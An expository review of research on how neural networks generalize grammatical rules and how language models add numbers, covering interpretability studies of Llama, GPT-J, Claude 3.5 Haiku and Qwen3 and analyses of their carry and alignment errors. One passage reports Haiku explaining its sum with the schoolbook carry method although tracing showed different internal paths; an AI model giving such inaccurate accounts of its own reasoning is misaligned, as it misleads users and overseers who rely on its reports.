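Networks trained on roughly as many words as a child hears did not learn the rule that children learn. This is consistent with children having an inborn bias, but also with their getting help from other evidence, since the networks learned only from text and children also see what people are talking about.

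Architecture was an early explanation for which of the two rules a network learns. In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) trained various networks to form questions and change verb tenses, using data that fit both a hierarchical rule and one based on word order. Every design choice they examined affected which rule the networks followed, even choices with no obvious connection to grammar. Only networks that processed sentences along the branches of a grammatical tree tended to follow the hierarchical rule in both tasks.

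Later experiments showed that networks can learn the hierarchical rule without a built-in tree. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024) attributes much of this result to the training objective. Transformers trained to predict every word of the statement and the question generalized by the hierarchical rule, while those trained on other objectives, such as producing only the question or filling in missing words, did not. But Yedetore and colleagues had also trained their networks to predict the next word, so this objective is not sufficient for every kind of data.

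*Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) identified a property of the training data that affects how networks generalize. The researchers trained transformers both to turn statements into questions and to copy other statements unchanged. The training questions always fit both rules. The researchers varied only the statements to be copied, and trained 50 networks with different random seeds on each variation.

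All the networks scored 100% on new questions of the kind they were trained on. All 50 failed to learn the main-clause rule when they had no copying task, or when the statements they copied had extra clauses at the end ("My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait"). The networks strongly favoured the main-clause rule when the copied statements were centre-embedded, with a clause in the middle ("My unicorn who doesn't sing does move"). To predict such sentences well, a network has to keep track of the main subject across the embedded clause, and this carried over to questions. This may also help explain the failure on speech to children, where sentences average five words and leave little room for a clause inside the subject.

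When the training data mixed the two kinds of statement, the outcome depended on chance. With the extra clause at the end of 10% of the copied statements, the runs that settled ended with scores near either 100% or 0% on the questions that distinguish the rules. In the other runs, scores on those questions kept swinging up and down throughout training while scores on ordinary questions stayed steady, so the rule such a network ends up with depends partly on when training stops.

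The variety of the training data also affected whether networks learned the main-clause rule. When the centre-embedded statements had fewer than five grammatical patterns, networks applied the rule to those patterns but could not extend it to new ones. They learned it reliably when there were 50 or more patterns. Testing only familiar patterns would have made both groups appear to have learned the human rule.

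### People and trained agents on hidden patterns

People have years of practice with language that a small network lacks. Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning*, compared people and networks on an unfamiliar game. The player sees a grid of 49 covered tiles, one of which is known to be red, and tries to uncover all the red tiles while uncovering as few blue ones as possible. The red tiles form a pattern that follows one of eight rules, such as making a symmetrical figure, a rectangle, or a shape and its copy.

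An agent could do well at this game by learning the rule or by learning which tiles tend to be red when their neighbours are. To distinguish between the two, Kumar and colleagues made boards they call metamers, named after colours that look the same but are different mixtures of light. For each rule, they trained a network to predict a hidden tile from the other 48. Then they started from random boards and repeatedly redrew each tile according to the network's predictions. These boards were not generated by any rule, but they had nearly the same statistics as the originals, including how often neighbouring pairs and triples of tiles matched.

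The researchers recruited 800 people, 50 for each of the 16 sets of boards, and trained separate agents on each set for two million games. The people, who received only brief instructions, did better on the boards with a rule than on the matched ones, while the agents did slightly better on the matched ones. People also beat the agents overall on the boards with a rule, despite having had far less practice. Three other network designs also did better on the matched boards.

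The pattern had exceptions. Symmetry gave people no significant advantage, and the main type of agent did better with the rule when the rule was a rectangle or a cross. Some individual moves were more informative than the averages. On one symmetrical board, the agent preferred a tile that had to be blue by symmetry, while most people chose one that had to be red.

The comparison shows that two million examples generated by a rule may not be enough to make an agent use that rule. Kumar and colleagues leave open whether networks with much broader training would learn to use it. The comparison does not show that people are born with a preference for rules, because adults bring a lifetime of experience with symmetry and rectangles to the game.

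### What carries over to larger models

All these networks are small or old by current standards, and the question-forming transformers had a vocabulary of 72 words. Qin and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for larger models or for models that learn many tasks at once. These specific mistakes should become rarer with more data, since a larger collection of text contains more of the unusual sentences that distinguish one rule from another. Yedetore and colleagues note that by 2020, networks trained on internet text were already scoring well on tests of yes/no questions.

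A high score on HANS would be weak evidence of how a recent model generalizes. The test sentences have been public since 2019, so they may be in the model's training data, and BERT did well after training on similar ones.

D'Amour and colleagues also repeated their image experiment with a larger network that had first trained on 300 million images. Two copies of ResNet-50 disagreed on 25% of ordinary photographs from the categories that ObjectNet covers and on 51% of the unusual ObjectNet photographs. Two copies of the larger network disagreed on 9% and 25%. Scale reduced disagreement on both sets, but the larger network's disagreement was still 2.7 times as high on the ObjectNet photographs as on the ordinary ones, compared with 2.1 times for ResNet-50.

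Newer studies still find the effect in small networks and specialized systems. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 79 transformers to form questions perfectly under training conditions. The transformers divided into a first-auxiliary group and a main-clause group, and small networks that judged strings of brackets also divided by rule. In medical imaging, *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations to show that, because of variation between seeds, researchers need more evidence to claim that one model outperforms another. These studies do not measure how often the problem affects the largest language models.

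Training a very large model from scratch a hundred times would be too expensive, but fine-tuning many copies of one pretrained model, as McCoy, Min and Linzen did, costs far less. Inputs on which the copies disagree are good candidates for human review, but a developer cannot treat agreement between copies as a sign that they have learned the human rule. All 100 copies of BERT failed on passive sentences, and all 50 of the question-forming transformers trained without centre-embedded examples failed to learn the rule that children choose.

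## How language models add numbers

At school, people learn to add in columns. To work out 36 + 59, a child adds the last digits, 6 + 9 = 15, writes down 5 and carries 1. She then adds 3 + 5 + 1 = 9, which gives 95. For the general rule, number the columns from right to left, starting at 0. Let a_k and b_k be the digits in column k, and c_k the carry into that column, with c_0 = 0. Then

digit k of the answer = (a_k + b_k + c_k) mod 10
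c_(k+1) = 1 if a_k + b_k + c_k is 10 or more, and 0 otherwise

where "mod 10" means the remainder after dividing by 10. The same rule applies in every column, so anyone who can follow it can add numbers of any length, given enough paper.

Language models receive the problem in a less convenient form because they read and write text as tokens, which are chunks of one or more characters. Llama 3, a family of models from Meta, has a separate token for each whole number from 0 to 999. It therefore receives 226 as one symbol instead of three digits, and has to produce a three-digit answer in one step. Other models have a token for each digit, but they write answers from left to right, whereas carries move from right to left.

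### A bag of heuristics for 226 − 68

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked for the procedure that four language models use for arithmetic. They concentrated on Llama3-8B and repeated the main experiments on the larger Llama3-70B and two older models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. The questions used numbers up to 300 and the four basic operations.

They first found the circuit, the subset of the network's components that does the arithmetic. They ran Llama3-8B on one question, such as 21 + 17, and stored the output of each component. Then they ran it on another, such as 226 − 68, replaced one component's output with the stored version, and measured how far the model's probabilities moved from 158 towards 38. A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operation sign to the final position in the text. The MLP layers in the second half of the network,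 which process each position separately, then produce the answer there.

To check that this circuit was sufficient, the researchers replaced everything outside it with its average output over all the arithmetic questions. They measured how strongly the model still favoured the correct answer, on a scale from 0 (every component replaced by its average) to 1 (the intact model). The circuit scored 0.96. In each later MLP layer, about 200 neurons (1.5%) were enough to keep the score high.

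Most of these neurons respond to a simple numerical pattern. Some respond when a number or the result falls within a certain range, others when it leaves a particular remainder, such as 2 after division by 5, or has a particular digit in a particular place. For 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of answers in that range. This requires only the approximate sizes of the two numbers.

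A simplified example shows how such clues can pick out 158. The first detector below is the one just described, and the other three are invented but of the same general types. Each detector adds one point to every answer that fits its pattern.

| Possible answer | Between 150 and 180 | Even | Ends in 8 | Between 130 and 160 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 148 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 157 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
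| **158** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **4** |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

Each detector also supports two of the wrong answers, but only 158 fits all four patterns. In the real model, many more neurons contribute, with different strengths. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the model has memorized many small rules that together usually produce the right answer, instead of following a robust algorithm or memorizing every answer.

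The researchers assigned 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one type of pattern. They compared the questions that fit a pattern with an equal number of questions that activated the neuron most, and counted a match if the two sets overlapped by at least 60%. This test is demanding for a narrow range but much weaker for a pattern such as "the first number is even", because half of all questions fit that pattern and a neuron unrelated to evenness would overlap by about 50%.

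Ablation, or switching neurons off, gives more direct evidence. Switching off all the neurons of one type reduced accuracy on questions that fit the pattern by an average of 29%, from 95% to about two-thirds. Accuracy on other questions fell less. The model could still answer many of the affected questions because other types of neuron also supported the correct answer. Switching off neurons of several types that matched a particular question did far more damage than switching off the same number of unrelated neurons.

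The account explains mistakes less well. In a sample of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the questions that Llama3-8B got wrong had more matching neurons on average, so a shortage of these neurons doesn't explain the errors. The neurons' total support for the correct answer was only slightly lower on those questions. The circuit analysis also used only questions that the models answered correctly, which were 95% of questions for Llama3-8B but only 43% for Pythia-6.9B and 37% for GPT-J.

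Nikankin and colleagues examined copies of Pythia-6.9B saved at many points in training and found no sign that the model replaced early heuristics with a general procedure. The final set of heuristics built up gradually, and switching off matching neurons badly damaged accuracy at every stage examined.

### Two paths to 95 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. Single neurons in such models often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers built an approximate copy of the network from 30 million artificial units, called features, that are easier to interpret. They then traced which features led to a given answer.

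"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes two main paths that the model uses to add 36 and 59. One path estimates the size of the sum. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92. The other path finds the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 activate an entry in a memorized table, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The two paths combine to give 95.

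Neither path has to carry the 1, because the rough estimate serves the same purpose. If the last digit is correct and the estimate is off by less than 5, the correct sum is the number nearest the estimate that ends in that digit. Here the estimate is off by 3, so the model gets 95 rather than 85 or 105. A model that treated long numbers as single quantities would need extremely accurate estimates to add them this way, since an error of 5 is about 5% of 95 but only 0.0005% of a million.

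The team at Anthropic tested the paths by changing features in the real model. When they suppressed the feature for a last digit of 6, the model answered 98, keeping the tens digit and taking the last digit from 9 + 9. But suppressing the feature for 9 gave 91, not the 92 expected from 6 + 6, so the two-path description is a simplification.

The model also uses the table entry for 6 and 9 outside questions written as sums. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in a list of academic references, where the model had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the answer is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When they replaced the entry with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. A memorized rule can therefore apply in contexts very different from explicit arithmetic, though this does not show that the same mechanism would work for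 much larger numbers.

When asked how it got 95, Haiku replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The researchers also traced its calculation in that conversation and found the same features as before. They think the model learned to describe addition from explanations people had written, but learned to add through a separate part of training. Its reply is therefore good evidence that it can describe the schoolbook method, but not that it used that method.

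Haiku may not compute every sum this way. Lindsey and colleagues present their cases as examples of what can happen inside the model, and estimate that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Numbers on circles and a helix

*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) describes models representing numbers as combinations of waves that repeat at different intervals. According to the summary in *Close enough?* (2026), slowly repeating waves help the model approximate the size of the answer, while rapidly repeating ones handle remainders, such as the last digit. The main evidence came from a version of GPT-2-XL further trained on arithmetic, and other models provided additional support.

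Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of numbers from 0 to 99. They found that one straight line and four circles described the models' representations of numbers well. As numbers increase, they move steadily along the line while going round the circles, once every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers. A line combined with one circle makes a helix, the shape of a coiled spring, and the researchers use the same word for the combination with four circles. Each number then has nine coordinates:

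a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

To add 36 and 59, a model can add their angles on each circle, as in the Clock method for modular addition. On the circle of 10, the numbers are 0.6 and 0.9 of a turn from the start. These add up to 1.5 turns, which ends halfway around the circle, at the position of every number ending in 5. On the circle of 100, 0.36 and 0.59 of a turn add up to 0.95, the position of 95.

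The circle of 100 would in principle be enough for this sum, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a small error could turn 95 into 94. On the circle of 10 they are 36 degrees apart. The model can use the circle of 100 for the approximate size and the circle of 10 for the exact last digit, much like the two paths in Haiku. The straight line helps to distinguish 95 from 195, which has the same position on all four circles.

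Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether GPT-J uses the helix. They gave it a question with the wrong first number, then replaced its internal representation of that number with the fitted helix for the right number. This raised the score of the right answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the model's own representation of the right number. A polynomial curve with the same number of terms raised it by only 3.09. Removing the helix from the representation did about as much damage as removing the whole representation.

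They also traced the order of the steps in GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the two helices to the final position. MLP layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. The evidence for this sequence is less detailed in the other two models. Even in GPT-J, the helix worked less well than a generic statistical summary of the representation when the task was dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 or solving a simple equation.

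*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B also uses ordinary addition for hours, days and months. To find the month five months after October, for example, the model appears to calculate 10 + 5 = 15 and then convert 15 to 3, or March, rather than go directly round a circle of twelve. The paper traces the addition to 28 neurons that write to waves of different lengths. Like the journal example, this is evidence of a reusable method, although it comes from one model and three kinds of cycle.

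### Carries that are not whole numbers

In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose that models that write one digit at a time represent the carry as a continuous quantity and then round it down. They studied Qwen3-4B, which has a separate token for each digit, on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers.

Let r_1 be the total of the digits in the next column to the right, r_2 the total in the column after that, and so on. The researchers define the carry potential of a column as

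Φ = r_1/10 + r_2/100 + r_3/1000 + …

In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units digits to 11. For the hundreds column, Φ = 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. Rounding down gives the true carry of 1, so the first digit of the answer, 651, is 1 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 6.

The schoolbook method works out each carry exactly, starting from the right. On the account that Wen and colleagues give, the model estimates Φ with some error and rounds the estimate down. If Φ is well away from a whole number, the error makes no difference. If the next two columns add up to 9 and 8, however, Φ is 0.98, and a small overestimate turns a carry of 0 into a carry of 1. The researchers model the errors as following a bell curve with a standard deviation σ, and obtain

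P(wrong carry) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

where δ is the part of Φ after the decimal point and Q(x) is the probability that a standard bell curve exceeds x. The value that best fits Qwen3-4B's mistakes is σ ≈ 0.05. The chance of a wrong carry is then about 34% when Φ is 0.98, 2% when it is 0.90, and practically zero when it is 0.50. The fitted curve accounts for 80% of the variation in the model's off-by-one errors across values of Φ.

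The researchers also tested the account by changing the model's activations along the direction that separates a lower carry from a higher one. Smaller changes altered the digit when Φ was near a whole number. They then trained probes, small programs that read information from a network's activations, to recover the column total and the carry potential. Correcting digits inconsistent with these readings raised the model's per-digit accuracy from 86.3% to 89.6%.

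The carry was the main source of error. In a stricter version of the correction, replacing the estimated carry with the true carry raised accuracy from 86.7% to 96.0%, while using the true column total raised it only to 90.5%. Wen and colleagues acknowledge they have not traced the full circuit. A probe can show that information is present in the activations, but not how the network calculates it.

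### How the accounts fit together

The bag of heuristics and the helix may largely describe the same process for small sums, and both research groups examined GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. The groups partly present their accounts as opposing theories, however. Nikankin and colleagues regard the Fourier account as only part of a more complex mechanism, while Kantamneni and Tegmark describe a definite algorithm.

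A neuron can turn a wave into a pattern detector by responding only near the wave's peaks. The wave cos(2π(n − 5)/10) equals 1 for every whole number n that ends in 5 and is at most 0.81 for any other, so a neuron that responds only when the wave is above 0.9 detects sums ending in 5. A neuron that responds near the peak of a wave of length 100 detects a range of sizes, though it needs the straight line to exclude numbers 100 higher or lower. Kantamneni and Tegmark could model the inputs of individual neurons in GPT-J with helices, as this explanation would require. On this explanation, the two groups are describing one mechanism at different levels, where the helix represents numbers and the heuristics are the neurons that respond to it.

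This explanation leaves some disagreements unresolved. Haiku has features for sums that begin with 9 or 95, which a few regular waves do not describe well. The helix also leaves out something important for operations other than addition. A complete helix would give the right answer for every pair of numbers on it, whereas a bag of heuristics can give wrong answers wherever its detectors are weak. GPT-J's representations change abruptly at 100, so the model may add larger numbers differently even if the helix describes smaller ones perfectly.

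The continuous carry comes from a different model and a different task, so it doesn't directly confirm or contradict the other accounts. It resembles the rough-size path in Haiku, because both use an approximate quantity to decide something that the schoolbook method works out exactly. But Wen and colleagues find that the digits 0 and 9 are far apart in Qwen3-4B's final layer, whereas on a circle they would be neighbours, so the circles in the other models may have no exact counterpart there.

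### Small models that learn exact carries

Transformers can learn to carry digits exactly if their training rewards it enough. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, trained small transformers only on addition. Seven two-layer models, for numbers of 5, 6 or 10 digits, all reached 99.9999% accuracy.

Because the models write the first digit of the answer first, they have to work out the carries in advance. Quirke and colleagues found that they begin by sorting each pair of digits into three groups:

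- A total of 10 or more definitely produces a carry.
- A total of 9 produces a carry only if it receives one from the right.
- A total of 8 or less never produces a carry.

The models then combine these results across the columns. In 44444 + 55556, the last pair of digits adds up to 10, which produces a carry. The other four pairs each add up to 9, so each passes the carry on, and the answer begins with 1. This method differs from the schoolbook procedure but gives the same answer for every pair of numbers of the right length. The researchers located the parts of the network that carry out each step, and confirmed their roles by replacing their outputs with averages.

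Memorization cannot explain the result, because there are 10 billion possible sums of two five-digit numbers (counting leading zeros) and the five-digit model saw fewer than 2 million examples in training. The choice of examples also mattered. Fewer than one sum in 10,000 needs a carry to pass through all five columns, so the researchers included more of these. An earlier one-layer model got about 99% of sums right but failed when a carry had to pass through three or more columns.

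The difference between these small models and large language models could come from the training data, the tokens, or the many other tasks a general model has to learn. Nikankin and colleagues note that models with a separate token for each digit might use a different method from the models they studied. Qwen3-4B has such tokens and still appears to estimate its carries, which suggests that separate digit tokens alone are not enough to produce an exact procedure. The small models are also exact only in a limited sense, since each learned to add numbers of one fixed length.

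### How people add in their heads

People don't always add in columns either. As Lindsey and colleagues point out, many people have memorized the table of one-digit sums, as Haiku has. The psychologist Robert Siegler showed in the 1980s that children use a mixture of strategies. The same child may remember one answer, count up from the larger number to find another, and work out a third from a similar sum she already knows. When Siegler asked children how they had solved each problem, they reported counting up only some of the time, although their average solution times had suggested that they nearly always did.

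Later research found that adults also combine memory with calculation, even for one-digit sums. They usually reject a wrong proposed answer faster if it is far from the right one, or if it is odd when the right one is even. These clues about size and parity are much like those Llama3-8B uses. Using heuristics therefore does not by itself show that a model adds in an inhuman way, and comparing the model with schoolbook addition exaggerates how much it differs from people.

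People also have a rule they can use to correct their first answer. Someone who says that 226 − 68 is 168 will normally change her mind after working through the columns, even if 168 felt right. She accepts the column method as the standard for her answer, and she can apply it to numbers she has never seen. She may still fail to notice that she needs to check, or make a mistake while checking.

The studies of large models found no comparable check within the calculation that produces a single token. Qwen3-4B's activations contain enough information to correct some of its wrong digits, but a separate program had to compare the readings and change the answer. A model can also write out the columns as text, so that each digit becomes part of the input for the next step. Haiku can evidently describe the rule, but in the exchange about 36 + 59 its description came after the answer, too late to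 affect it.

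## Arithmetic on longer numbers, harder carries and other formats

The accounts of how language models add imply that their mistakes should cluster. A model that estimates carries from approximate sizes should go wrong mainly when the estimate is close to the boundary between a carry of 0 and a carry of 1. A model that receives digits in chunks may also have trouble lining up the two numbers. Someone who adds in columns from right to left applies the same rule in each column, so she should find no column much harder than another.

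### Errors in sums of up to 100 digits

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) gave several models about 10,000 sums each, 100 for every length from 1 to 100 digits. Each sum added two random numbers of the same length, and the prompt asked for only the answer. The models included Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were current in 2025. Every model working without a calculator became much less accurate as the numbers grew, and most already made a noticeable share of mistakes at 20 digits. The decline was uneven, and models sometimes did better on longer numbers than on shorter ones.

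Two kinds of mistake account for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. One kind is a shifted operand, where the model adds the numbers as though their digits were misaligned. The correct sum of 555555 and 123456 is 679011, but shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5555550 + 123456 = 5679006. Bie and colleagues counted an answer as shifted if at least its first six digits matched a misaligned sum. They allowed shifts of up to ten places, and a random answer would match about 0.002% of the time.

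The other kind of error is a borderline carry, where the model carries a 1 from a column that adds up to 9, or fails to carry from a column that adds up to 10, counting any carry into the column. Examples are 10 + 19 = 39 and 11 + 19 = 20. Borderline carries made up most of Opus 4.1's errors, while shifts made up most of GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

The size of a typical shift matched the size of the model's tokens. GPT-4o and Opus 4.1, which appear to receive digits in groups of three, most often moved a number by three places. The Gemini models and the smaller Gemma 3, which appear to receive one digit at a time, usually moved a number by one place. GPT-5 also receives groups of three, counted from the left, so a 20-digit number arrives as six groups of three and a leftover pair. It was significantly more accurate when the number's length was a multiple of three. But the models with single-digit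 tokens tended to make more shifts, so larger tokens are not the cause of shifts in general.

### A fixed risk at each borderline carry

Bie and colleagues propose a simple model of the carry errors. At each borderline carry, a language model has the same probability p of making a mistake, whatever happened at the others, and it gets every other column right. A sum with n borderline carries then comes out right with probability

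P(correct) = (1 − p)^n

About a fifth of the columns in random sums are borderline, so a 40-digit sum has about 8 of them. If a model gets each borderline column wrong with probability p = 2%, it gets the whole sum right 0.98^8 ≈ 85% of the time. For a 100-digit sum, with about 20 borderline columns, it is right 0.98^20 ≈ 67% of the time.

The researchers tested the formula on sums with exactly 15 borderline carries. They chose p to match each model's error rate on those sums, then counted how many borderline carries the model got right before its first mistake. The counts often followed the prediction closely, especially for Gemma 3. Several models did better than predicted at the last borderline carry.

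These mistakes occur where we would expect them if the models used the continuous carry that Wen and colleagues described in Qwen3-4B. When a model adds two numbers, a column is borderline exactly when the carry potential Φ passed to the column on its left is at least 0.9 and less than 1.1, close to the threshold of 1. On this account, a carry potential of 0.99 is much more likely to cause a mistake than one of 0.91, but the formula gives both the same p. The agreement is also indirect, because Wen and colleagues examined a small model and Bie and colleagues examined only the large models' answers.

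### Late carries that change early digits

A borderline carry is hard for a model that writes from left to right because the digits that decide it may be several columns away. In 147 + 255, the hundreds digits add up to 3 and the tens digits to 9, so the first digit of the answer depends on the units. The units add up to 12, which carries a 1 into the tens. That brings the tens to 10, which carries a 1 into the hundreds, and the answer is 402.

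In 2025, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, in *The Lookahead Limitation*, proposed that language models look only one column ahead. If the next column adds up to 8 or less, the model assumes no carry, and if it adds up to 10 or more, the model assumes a carry. At exactly 9, it has to guess. The researchers tested several models on sets of 100 sums with different patterns of carries. These are the shares of completely correct answers for two models that write one digit at a time:

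| Example | Pattern | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 231 + 124 | No carry | 99% | 100% |
| 236 + 125 | Carry from the units stops at the tens | 100% | 99% |
| 252 + 163 | Carry from the tens | 100% | 100% |
| 246 + 155 | Tens add up to 9, with a carry from the units | 77% | 94% |
| 256 + 142 | Tens add up to 9, with no carry | 71% | 80% |

The models had trouble only where one column of lookahead is not enough, but they did better there than the hypothesis allows. A model that ignored the units could not distinguish the last two patterns. Always guessing a carry would raise its score on one but lower it on the other, so the two scores could not add up to more than 100% except by luck. The actual scores add up to 148% for Mistral-7B and 174% for Gemma-2-9B. Both models must get some information from the units, as they would if they made a noisy estimate of the whole carry.

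Baeumel and colleagues also use the hypothesis to calculate an upper limit on accuracy. A model with one column of lookahead, they find, would get the first digit right in 97.4% of sums of two numbers. They assume that all 19 possible column totals are equally common. But with random digits the total is 9 in 10% of cases, and a model that guessed wrong in half of those would have a limit of 95%. Gemma-2-9B scored 98.8%, which is above both limits.

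The hypothesis is better at predicting how accuracy falls when there are more numbers to add. With four numbers, the carry into the next column can be anything from 0 to 3, so column totals such as 7, 8, 17 or 28 also leave the carry uncertain. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256, the tens digits add up to 28, and the carry into the hundreds is 2 or 3 depending on the units. The predicted accuracy for the first digit falls to 88%. The models' accuracy followed the prediction closely at first, but was lower than predicted with about eight or more numbers.

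The researchers also located part of the mechanism in Gemma-2-9B, a set of neurons associated with the tens digit. They ran the model on sums such as 347 + 231, but replaced these neurons' activity with that from a sum such as 347 + 482, in which the tens produce a carry. Across 200 tests, the probability of the original hundreds digit fell by 49.6 percentage points, and the probability of the digit one higher rose by 48.8 points. These neurons therefore pass a carry from the tens to the hundreds.

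### Small models trained on every two-digit sum

Nobody outside the company that built a commercial model knows exactly which sums it was trained on. Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, removed this uncertainty by training very small transformers on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. These sums include all 200 single-column cases (100 pairs of digits, each with and without an incoming carry). So if a network fails on three-digit numbers, the reason cannot be that a single-column case was missing from its training.

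The networks failed, and Shintani separated the causes by adding different kinds of training examples. One cause was layout. A network that got 92% of sums right in the trained layout, such as 49+07=056, got 0.08% right when the same numbers had an extra zero in front, as in 049+007=0056. Training on both layouts raised accuracy on the padded sums to 44%, but accuracy on sums of actual three-digit numbers stayed close to zero.

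Another cause was that two rules fit the training data. The training numbers had no hundreds digit, or only a zero there, so the hundreds digit of the answer always equalled the carry from the tens. The networks learned to use that position only to show whether the tens had carried, instead of also adding the hundreds digits. Adding examples chosen to distinguish the two rules reversed the networks' preference, but adding the same number of extra copies of familiar sums did not.

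After that repair, a network got the upper digits right in up to 69% of three-digit sums but the whole answer right in fewer than 5%, because it attached the wrong lower digits. Training on examples that showed the lower digits together with the correct upper ones raised whole-answer accuracy to 54–70%, depending on the pattern of carries, and to 72–75% in a somewhat larger network. When the larger network got the upper digits right but the answer wrong, the mistake was nearly always in the tens digit alone. In a separate experiment, training on examples aimed at that mistake raised accuracy on the hardest sums from 66% to 82%.

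The column rule covers all these cases, since a leading zero doesn't change a number and the hundreds column works like the tens. Shintani's networks had only one or two layers, so their failures are weak evidence about large models. The failures do show that a network can be trained on every single-column case without learning how to combine them.

### Words, code and reversed digits

Large language models are trained on numbers in many formats, and some of their internal mechanisms work across formats. Researchers have found that in each of three Llama-3 models, one compact set of neurons contributes to the answer whether a problem appears in symbols, as a word problem or as Python code. The neurons detect the same types of numerical pattern in each format. When a model failed in one format, the researchers copied in the activity of these neurons from a successful attempt in another. This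 corrected most of the wrong answers, including more than 97% of those in addition and subtraction. A model that can solve a problem in symbols but not in words may therefore be using the same neurons in both cases, with the wrong activity in one, rather than two different algorithms.

Changing how the digits are written causes more trouble. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) tested Olmo-3-7B, whose developers also released versions from earlier stages of training. The final version got 86% of ordinary sums right, but 57% when it had to write the answer backwards, starting with the units, and 56% when there was a vertical bar between the digits of the two numbers.

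The reversed answer is the more informative test because it should make column addition easier. A system that starts with the units can compute each carry before it writes the next digit. But the comparison used different sums for each format, and a model may also fail because it does not follow the unusual instruction correctly.

Dalton also found an apparent exception to the lookahead limit. Olmo-3 did best, with at least 96.8% correct, on sums in which a carry passes through every column. It did worst on sums whose digits look likely to produce a long chain of carries but do not. The long-chain problems may have been easy or familiar, since 9999 + 1 was in both the test and the model's published training data.

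### How these errors compare with human ones

People also misalign columns and forget carries when they add on paper. But Bie and colleagues found that the models' carry errors were concentrated at totals of 9 and 10. The column method gives a person no reason to forget a carry more often after a total of 10 than after 17, because both require adding 1 to the next column. The three-place shifts also follow the boundaries between tokens, which a person working on paper never encounters.

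Adding from left to right in one's head is a closer comparison. Someone who adds 246 and 155 this way might begin with "three hundred and ninety" and then notice that the units bring the total to 401. She can correct herself, but a model that has already written a 3 has to continue from it. Baeumel and colleagues observed that a model in this position tends to write 391, which is close to the correct answer, rather than 301, which has the correct last two digits. This resembles the rough estimate of size that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add 36 and 59.

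These errors are cases where machines fail to generalize as people do. Most long sums count as uncovered inputs in the disagreement bound, so a test on short sums might not have predicted the errors.

### Whether written working replaces the internal algorithm

If a model writes out the columns from right to left, each carry is in the text before the model needs it. This might replace the heuristics for long sums with the method taught at school, although the model would still need some internal way to add each pair of digits.

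Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, looked for signs of a consistent method in how accuracy changes with length. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on eight repetitive tasks, and all three models could write out their reasoning first. On their account, attention is slightly inaccurate each time the model picks out the digits it needs. The inaccuracies build up over a problem of length c, and the model writes a wrong digit when the total error crosses a threshold. Their general formula has one parameter for the amount of noise, r, and another for the number of directions in which the error can point. With two directions it reduces to

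accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²))

If r is 0.0001, for example, accuracy is 99.8% at 40 digits, 63% at 100 and 22% at 200. The curve stays almost flat for short problems and then drops quickly, whereas (1 − p)^n declines from the beginning.

Raju and Netrapalli report that a formula giving every output digit an independent chance of error fits their data poorly. This is in tension with the results of Bie and colleagues, but their formula counted only borderline carries, and their main test held the number of those carries fixed instead of comparing different lengths.

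On ordinary addition, the curve fitted the results for Flash and DeepSeek R1 but failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose accuracy changed erratically with length. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that Pro was using different methods for different lengths. They wrote a new prompt telling the models to split each number into a list of digits, combine the digits in a prescribed way and write down every intermediate result. They avoided the word "addition" so that the models would not use a method they had already learned. With this prompt, the curve fitted the results for all three models.

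This is good evidence that the prescribed steps changed how Pro reached its answers. It does not show that Pro followed the steps exactly, because the curve measures only how often the final answer is right, and accuracy still fell with length. People using the column method also make more mistakes on longer sums, so the decline is not by itself evidence that Pro used an inhuman procedure.

Dalton examined the effect of written working more directly. On the 291 problems it finished both ways, the final version of Olmo-3 got 86.9% of sums right when it gave only the answer and 93.1% when it wrote out its working. The working turned 32 wrong answers into right ones, but also 14 right answers into wrong ones. Writing out the working produced no statistically significant gain at two earlier stages of training, though Dalton could not establish that the effect was larger at the final stage.

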